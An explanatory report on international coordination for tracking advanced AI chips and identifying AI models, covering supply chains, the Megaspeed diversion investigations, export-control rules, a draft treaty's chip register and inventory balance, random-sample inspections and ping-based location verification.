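# International coordination and data sharing for tracking AI chips and identifying AI models worldwide

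## What a global register of chips and models would do, and why one country cannot run it

A global register of AI chips and models would be a shared set of records showing where the world's most powerful AI hardware is, who uses it, and which AI models are produced with it. No such register existed in early December 2026, but governments held parts of the information. The United States licensed exports of advanced chips, the European Union placed duties on developers of the largest models, and police and customs officers in several countries asked one another for help case by case. Many proposals for governing advanced AI assume that someone can combine these partial records.

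An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model, which means repeatedly feeding it data, measuring how wrong its answers are, and adjusting the weights. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer requests. Both training and running a model consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that do enormous numbers of these at once. This computing power is called compute. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's knowledge.

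One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a treaty could set its limits in either. The EU's AI Act uses the total, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then need 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the EU's threshold. A thousand would need 290 days. A record of who owns how many chips therefore shows the largest training run an owner could have completed by a given date, but not what the owner did train.

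*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for starting with hardware. Training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, which makes them detectable. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Computing operations can be counted, which gives regulators a rough proxy for what a model can do. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, fewer than two dozen factories can make these chips, and manufacturers already tag them with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The essay described a registry that could store each number with its owner and update the entry at every sale.

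A working regime would have to answer four questions:

- Where are the chips? The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, Koopmanschap and Barten report, but its catalogue of large data centres covers buildings with only 15% of the chips. Finding the owner is a good deal easier than finding the address.
- Who uses them? Often someone other than the owner, because cloud companies rent chips out, and the tenant may be acting for somebody else.
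- What do large runs produce? The same thousand chips can train one big model or do hundreds of unrelated small jobs.
- Which model is this? An investigator looking at, say, a hacking tool sees a model's answers under whatever name its operator chose, and needs to know who trained it.

### Following one chip

An Nvidia processor may end up in a Malaysian data centre, rented to a Chinese company. Nvidia designs it in California, where the US government has full legal power over the company and few other chip designers to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, two components that every leading AI chip needs.

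TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processor itself, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Taiwan's government has authority over TSMC's factories and order books, but a customer listed in an order book can be a front for another buyer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through such fronts, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The United States also regulates manufacturing from abroad, through a rule that requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

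The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data. Only Micron, an American firm, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make it. The South Korean government could therefore count much of the world's supply as it leaves the factory, but wouldn't learn which processors it will join. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon, using a packaging process called CoWoS that has no rival at comparable scale. The finished product has a number on it, so this is probably the best point in the supply chain to open a register entry.

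Chips become harder to trace after packaging. Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build them into servers and sell the servers to data centre operators, directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). A company called NationGate does some of the assembly in Malaysia. Customs officers then see a metal box rather than the chips inside it. In March 2025, discussing a fraud case over a batch of servers, Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips". Fortune reported that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

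Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is an example of the last steps, resale and rental. US officials suspect it of helping China obtain the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed bought its servers through Aivres, a Californian arm of the Chinese manufacturer Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia. Singapore's company filings show that a firm called Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, that the same two people are the only listed officers of both, and that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Such filings don't include the hardware's serial numbers or addresses.

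Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, was a tenant of DayOne, a separate company that operates data centres. Malaysia can see the building, the electricity it draws and the servers that came through customs, but it can't automatically see who is logged in. Megaspeed's clients included the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online, and US rules at the time allowed Chinese firms to rent chips outside China. Renting sends no goods across a border, although the data sometimes travels physically. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal story, which Malaysia said it was checking, that Chinese engineers flew in with hard drives full of training data to build models on Nvidia chips there.

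Several governments have tried to work out what happened in the Megaspeed case. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and sent agents to Singapore the next month for an on-site check with local officers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Indonesian police raided another subsidiary in early 2026 after the FBI asked them to trace chips. Soeriaatmadja's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) reports that they found empty server racks and no chips. In mid-November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to establish whether Speedmatrix had re-exported anything, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

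Nvidia has repeatedly said that no evidence of diversion has turned up. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). By then, four governments had spent up to two years on this one company, and none had published a count of its chips.

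The US lead in chip design helps Washington refuse sales more than it helps it track chips after a sale. The Asterisk essay argued that the United States could set up a tracking regime almost unilaterally because American companies design nearly all the leading chips. But the chips come from factories abroad and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, which makes diversion much harder for US officers to spot, according to an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

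Asking the host country does not always help. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and acts only when someone breaks Singaporean law. A register that depended on American companies would also not cover chips that Huawei designs and sells inside China.

### Following one model

Models are harder to track than chips. Suppose a company in China trains a model and publishes its weights. A German firm downloads them, trains the model a little further on its own data and renames it. A hosting company in Brazil rents chips and sells access to the new model, and someone uses it to defraud a bank in Canada.

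Beijing can ask the original developer which chips, how many FLOP and what data went into the first training run. Berlin may never learn that the model was altered, since further training can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. Ansari lists such fine-tuning as a possible way around compute thresholds, along with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Brazil's authorities can find a company with rented servers, and the Canadian investigators have some text. Nothing passed through customs, and a model file has no equivalent of a chip's identifying number unless someone has built a recognisable pattern into the weights or the answers, or identified one afterwards.

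The chip register helps with only part of this. It could lead investigators to the Chinese training run, if they already knew which run to look for. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so once the weights are public, it could be running in many more places.

The United States briefly had a rule that treated weights as an export. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but only closed ones, whose developers do not publish the weights. It would not have covered the published model in the example. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

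### Three aims that need different amounts of sharing

How much information governments have to share with each other depends on what they want to use it for. Export control, oversight of AI companies and treaty verification are all discussed in the literature as "tracking compute", but they have very different requirements.

Enforcing export controls needs the least international cooperation. The exporting country has to learn where its chips went and who uses them, so that it can keep them from a rival. It doesn't have to open its own data centres to outsiders, and the rival doesn't have to take part. Information flows only from transit and host countries to the exporter, and it can be incomplete. The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. Tavenner reports that the realistic goal is to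 break up large smuggling rings, because stopping every chip is impossible. By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

National law has also gone furthest here. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a rating of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The same rule added licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and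 Brazil. A bill called the Chip Security Act would go further by requiring companies to track their advanced processors, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress was still considering chip legislation on 3 December.

To oversee frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, a regulator needs information about the training run and the model as well as the hardware, which the developer may have rented in another country. The EU uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, an October 2023 order required reporting on, among other things, clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers.

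Ansari finds that all three rely on compute figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A regulator could compare those figures with a foreign data centre's records of how many chips a developer rented and for how long. Because the developers in this case are known and mostly willing to talk, a few governments could make a lot of progress by exchanging a few kinds of record.

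Under a treaty that limits AI development, rivals would have to open their records to each other, and any gap might hide a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking that monitored data centres comply, following new chips from the factory into monitored data centres, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, as violations come to need less compute and smaller sites begin to matter. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million chips to a named company. About 1.1 million of these are in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. An export-control agency could treat the untraced chips as leads to investigate, but treaty inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them.

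Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. None of the eight is in force, and Ansari describes such international schemes as concepts or in early negotiation. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that tracking new chips would work, because so few factories make them. However, they are judging only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that made up much of the visible difficulty in the Megaspeed case.

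## What states would declare about their AI chips

Two governments that want to compare their stocks of AI chips have to count them in the same way. A simple count of chips is misleading because one new chip can have the computing capacity of several old ones. Researchers therefore usually measure stocks in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put this unit into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and they acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet. They define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or a Total Processing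 Performance (TPP) of 15,824. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second. Each step is one multiplication plus one addition, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 does 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

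Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the formula corrects for that by multiplying by bit length. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Multiplying by 8 gives 15,832, almost the same rating.

Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*, uses a slightly different conversion. It divides each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, using 16-bit speed for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Those chips would get about half the credit they get under TPP, so a treaty would have to settle on one method.

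Suppose a country has 30,000 AI chips of three kinds:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 11,500 |
| Older chip (312 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second) | 15,000 | 312 ÷ 989 = 0.315 | about 4,730 |
| Total | 30,000 | | about 26,230 |

The older chips are half of the fleet but only 18% of its capacity. China's real holdings show a similar gap, with about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, according to a report from Taipei, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

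H100-equivalents work best for measuring training capacity. Running a finished model also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and the unit leaves both out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty covering the use of models as well as their training would probably need a second measure in its register.

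### What the draft register contains

The draft treaty would bind a coalition led by the United States and China. Article V would require each member to declare every "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be a covered cluster, but two would not, because they would only equal the limit.

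(The number 15,824 occurs in two places in the draft, which is confusing. It is one H100's TPP, 989 × 16 bits, and also the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP per second, 989 × 16 chips. The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,184.)

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s based on how much training such a cluster could do. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half its theoretical speed, the cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which their treaty requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty prohibits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be safer in theory, but small clusters are hard to find, and Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

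The duties on each member would run as follows:

- Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, it files a register of its covered clusters and moves them into declared facilities. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and serial numbers "where available".
- It sends a corrected register at least every 90 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips are going abroad, the sending and receiving states agree the route and custody with the treaty's technical body.
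- It keeps broken and surplus chips on the books as if they worked until inspectors have overseen their destruction and a certificate records it. Nobody may salvage or sell the parts without permission.

Article VI would require monitoring of new chips from the fabrication of the processor and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could expect approval to sell chips to each other but refusal for sales to outsiders, which Scher and colleagues present as a reason to join.

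Monitoring new chips matters more than the quarterly filings because the stock grows so quickly. The world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 27% every 90 days. A register based only on quarterly declarations would therefore omit about a fifth of that capacity just before each update.

The 120-day period is also a compromise. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version, in which states would declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would then have less to check at once, but owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them.

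### Matching one country's records against another's

Most AI chips appear in several separate records, and a false declaration has to match all of them. The packaging plant records a serial number. The exporter reports which numbers it shipped and to whom, the importer confirms which arrived, and the data centre's entry in the register lists which are installed.

Suppose a plant in Taiwan reports selling 10,000 chips to a buyer in Malaysia. Taiwan's export record lists all 10,000, Malaysia's import record lists 9,600, and the register of Malaysian clusters lists 9,500. Investigators would then know which 400 chips went missing between the two ports and which 100 arrived but are not in a declared cluster, and they could ask the shipper about the 400 and the buyer about the 100. They could also look for a serial number that appears in two places, which suggests a copied label, or one that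 no monitored plant issued, which points to an undeclared factory.

Customs offices don't exchange serial numbers in this way today, but even crude trade statistics can reveal possible smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz compared these figures for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found them consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is good evidence that something was wrong with the Malaysian records, but it doesn't show which servers were involved or what was inside them.

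Trade statistics also rely on customs codes that lump AI chips together with ordinary processors and computers, as World Trade Atlas notes about its own figures, and they count a chip that arrives inside a machine as part of the machine. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips, net of exports, to meet its needs, yet official figures show chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3% of the world total. A chip register would therefore need customs officers to record the serial numbers of the chips inside each server. The United States moved toward this in March 2025, when it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025).

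Matching also fails when the paperwork is in order but the buyer is a front company. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that sent the servers on to China. In a scheme like that, the exporter's and importer's records can agree on every serial number delivered to the front company, so only a check on what the company still has would expose the diversion.

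### The balance

That check is a sum, and nuclear inspectors do the same one with uranium and plutonium. For any country or company, over any period:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction − closing stock = chips unaccounted for

Take a country that makes no AI chips. It declares 400,000 H100-equivalents in January, imports 120,000 during the year, exports 10,000 and destroys 5,000 under supervision. In December inspectors count 498,000:

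400,000 + 0 + 120,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 − 498,000 = 7,000

The missing capacity is only 1.4% of the closing stock, but at the 40% efficiency typical of large runs, 7,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about six weeks. A treaty with limits this low would need a far more accurate count than accountants usually expect for warehouse stock.

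A state could have 7,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, for many innocent reasons. The chips may be on a ship or in a server maker's warehouse. Nvidia and other vendors often book a sale when they deliver to the company that assembles the servers, and installation can then take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from Epoch AI's newsletter, estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Comparing sales with working data centres on that date would therefore have left 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

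Other gaps come from the records. A technician may have thrown away dead chips without a certificate. A clerk may have entered the wrong model and so the wrong conversion factor, so it would be safer to do the sum for each type of chip and convert afterwards. Owners may also have split off small groups of chips that fall below the reporting limit.

Later declarations help to separate these cases. If the 7,000 chips were in transit, the next closing count will include them, and that period will show a surplus of 7,000 that cancels the gap. Clerical errors should go in both directions over several years. A gap that stays, or grows by a few thousand each year, is harder to explain innocently.

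A balance of zero doesn't prove honesty either. If the same country left 50,000 H100-equivalents out of both its January and December declarations, its true stocks would be 450,000 and 548,000, but the sum would still come to 7,000. The equation can detect chips that disappear after being recorded but not chips that were never recorded, so everything depends on the opening count.

### Counting the world's chips from outside

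Epoch AI's database, which measures chips in H100-equivalents, is the best public attempt at an opening count. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 20.2 million chips, but it is almost certainly also in H100-equivalents, since it matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025.

Google was the largest owner at that date, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held over 70%. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data because they rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's.

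Epoch AI puts "a significant minority" of the total under "Other". Chinese owners hold 1.1 million of the 4.5 million without a named owner, which leaves 3.4 million, or 17% of the world total. Epoch AI knows who owns some of these, since its charts also put some smaller owners, such as Tesla, under "Other".

These estimates come mostly from financial data. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides chip companies' reported revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips. It then splits the chips among buyers, using analysts' estimates and companies' remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI assigns shares of about 21% to Microsoft and 13% to Meta for 2025. Epoch AI also checks whether those shares fit what the two companies reported spending on equipment.

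Small errors in such a method can have large effects. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total, which is as much capacity as a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s.

The owner figures also go out of date quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that just over 60 large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the capacity deployed worldwide. This implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the figure for the end of 2025. That total is rough because the estimate includes unfinished sites.

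In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate count by country, based on customs records and the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It found that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. 何 reported that the American share was 78% for the first half of 2026. A count by country differs from a count by owner because an American company's chips may be in Malaysia, so a treaty register would need both the owner and the address in the same entry.

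### Who would keep the register

Scher and colleagues give the job to a new treaty organisation, the Coalition Technical Body. The United States and China would sit above it on an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. The big advantage is that both countries would have to file declarations. Such a body could also compare Taiwan's factory records with China's imports without either government having to trust the other's calculations. But it needs a treaty first, and the United States or China could veto rule changes it disliked.

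One government could start a chip register much sooner. In a report written before the 2024 American election, the research group Convergence Analysis considered a register run by the US Commerce Department. It found that registering new chips would be fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the department would need only two or three companies to cooperate. Keeping the register accurate would be harder, because American law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The group suggested extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and cutting off companies that failed to report. It expected allies to object to this as American surveillance, and doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security had the money to run the scheme.

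A register like this would suit export control but be a poor basis for a treaty. China would have no reason to accept an American list as proof of which chips the United States holds, and the list would leave out those made by Huawei.

Non-profit groups can work without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI already publishes its data and corrects it in public. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used six months of government records to trace diverted chips and found a consistent pattern of movement. It counted only chips that documents mentioned explicitly, so it considers its total almost certainly too low. Such groups can embarrass a state that files a false figure, but they can't force a company to hand over serial numbers. A state might also hesitate to give a private organisation what amounts to a list of targets, so whoever keeps the register would need rules on who may read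 it.

A mix of these seems more realistic than any one alone. Governments could collect serial numbers under their own laws and file them with a common body, while outside researchers publish totals that would make large omissions embarrassing. Allies could begin without China, but until China joined, the data would help only with export control.

### Where registers break

Chips already in use are the hardest to register, because their owners may have bought them years ago through several resellers and no inspector watched them leave the factory. This difficulty arguably matters little. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 15% of it in two years, even if none wear out.

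Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden cluster remains dangerous even after the world has built many larger ones. They add that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by about two-thirds each year. On that trend, two years from now a hidden cluster of 7,000 H100s could train a model that would take 63,000 today. This argument is persuasive for a treaty that bans certain training runs everywhere. For export control, which aims to limit a rival's overall capacity, registering only new chips would still help a good deal.

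Resale is the next weak point, because a company can import chips lawfully, appear in the register and then resell some of them. C4ADS notes that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as insinuating that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Comparing the company's imports with its holdings applies the balance equation to a single company, but there is no agreed closing count to settle whether any chips are missing.

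Buyers could also split their purchases. Hiding 7,000 H100s below the reporting limit would take about 440 sites of 16 chips each. The draft forbids states to break up clusters to avoid declaring them, but it calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. Registering every sale was considered but rejected, because few loose chips are expected to remain once the clusters are declared.

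Repairs would produce much of the daily paperwork. A data centre sends a faulty server back to the manufacturer, which replaces some chips and returns it with new serial numbers. Under the draft, each trip would need two weeks' notice and approval, and each failed chip would have to be destroyed under supervision. If these rules were relaxed, an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. A workable system might let approved repair centres swap chips one for one and have inspectors count the failed ones in batches.

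Chips that cloud companies design for themselves are harder to trace than Nvidia's because nobody sells them on the open market. Google's own chips came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. A register built around sales by Nvidia and AMD would have missed them all. Outsiders also struggle to count these chips. According to its *Changelog* for chip sales, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million units after Amazon disclosed figures. Epoch AI's count by owner leaves out the smaller numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design.

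This problem is easier to solve than resale because there are only a few of these companies, and outside manufacturers make their chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If manufacturers had to report what they deliver, their reports would cover these chips whether or not anyone later sold them.

For AI chips made in China, both the maker and the buyer are Chinese, so no foreign exporter or customs office has a record to check against China's declaration. The production figure in the balance would therefore come from China alone. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has seen no evidence of large sales abroad. Article VI would put monitors in Chinese chip plants and stop production wherever the monitors could not work. Without that access, other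 states could estimate China's output from its imports of memory and manufacturing equipment, but they would get a range rather than a list of serial numbers.

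## Checking that declared chips are where the register says

Owners supply the entries in a chip register, so someone else has to check them. An inspector can visit the data centre, or a computer in a known place can send the chip a signal and time the reply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare the two methods for agreements between states. Inspections could begin immediately, but the host state has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Remote checks avoid this, but they need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering.

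In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) are more optimistic about remote checks. They think exporters could introduce these checks within about a year, using security features that chips already have. Their aim is to raise smugglers' costs, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a rich and determined state is trying to cheat.

### Inspecting a random sample

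Inspectors don't have to see every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance of hitting at least one missing chip is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^sample size

With 1% missing and 300 chips checked, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For that level of confidence the sample has to be roughly 3 divided by the share missing, however large the whole stock is. The table applies this to several stocks, treating every chip as an H100:

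| Chips declared | Chips missing | Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | about 300 |
| 500,000 | 7,000 | 1.4% | about 210 |
| 5,000,000 | 7,000 | 0.14% | about 2,140 |
| 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Seven thousand missing H100s are therefore ten times harder to notice in a fleet the size of Google's than in a medium-sized country's. One missing chip may be a clerical error, so inspectors who find a gap would still have to count every chip at that site.

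The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a fake. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors allege that the accused, including an executive of the server maker, deceived inspectors with non-working replicas bearing copied labels after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, examine its labels and check the identity of the staff who meet them. If inspectors recognised only half of such replicas, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding a 1% gap, and it would take about 600 checks to raise that chance back to 95%.

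Inspectors need a current list of chips to draw from, and BIS, the US export-control agency, mostly lacks one. Its records show how many chips a buyer has received, but not how many it still has. Export rules require only data centres with a special pre-approved status to keep inventory logs, and those data centres report twice a year. The 90-day declarations in the draft treaty would give inspectors a much better list to start from.

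Chips could be moved between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install security cameras after the first count, so that later visits mostly confirm that nothing has moved. This is plausible for a few hundred large sites but hard to imagine for every 16-chip cluster in the draft treaty. Even export control is short of staff. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to close the gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

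### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key and notes how long the answer took.

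The distance to the chip is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If an answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km.

Suppose the chip is registered in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. If the chip responds in 10 milliseconds, it can't be on Hainan, an island in China's far south that is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A radio link can be faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. It could still be in Singapore itself or on Sumatra.

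Detours and busy networks only add time, so a correctly declared chip often looks farther away than it is. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip is somewhere else. Measuring delays from several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two technical problems: turning delays into distances and combining the distances into one location. Some methods search for the point that best fits all the measurements.

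Ruling out a country is harder when its border is close. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network delays alone could easily take that long. C4ADS also found smugglers sending restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, among other countries. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as much less precise than GPS, but precise enough for export control and harder to fake.

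The private key is the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a worldwide register would require telling millions of nearly identical chips apart.

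Pings also reach only chips that are switched on and connected. If a chip doesn't respond, it could be sitting in a warehouse, which is allowed, or it could be being smuggled.

### What other countries would have to allow

A single country can install the software, but location checks abroad need help from the countries where the chips are.

Checking the location of chips near Hanoi requires a server in Vietnam. If only Vietnam's government controls it, other states have to trust the server's clock. Joint custody of the server would help, as would adding servers in neighbouring countries and requiring all the measurements to agree.

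Other states also have to trust the keys. The manufacturer normally installs them, and Nvidia already runs a service that uses them to confirm a chip's software state, though not its location. A treaty body could store each chip's public key in the register beside its serial number, so that any member could check a signature. Public keys are safe to share, but it is hard to know that each one belongs to a single real chip, which is why Scher and Thiergart say both approaches depend on securing the supply chain. For chips made by Huawei, someone outside China would have to watch Huawei install the keys.

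The host state also has to consent to foreign queries. Data centres commonly block unexpected traffic, so operators would need permission, and probably a legal duty, to let the signals through. Singapore already declines to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and might not impose that duty to help the United States enforce its own. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the necessary cooperation doesn't exist. It adds that location alone reveals little, because a processor in Singapore may serve an American company or a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to treating location as proof of lawful use, but it doesn't apply to a chip found in the wrong country.

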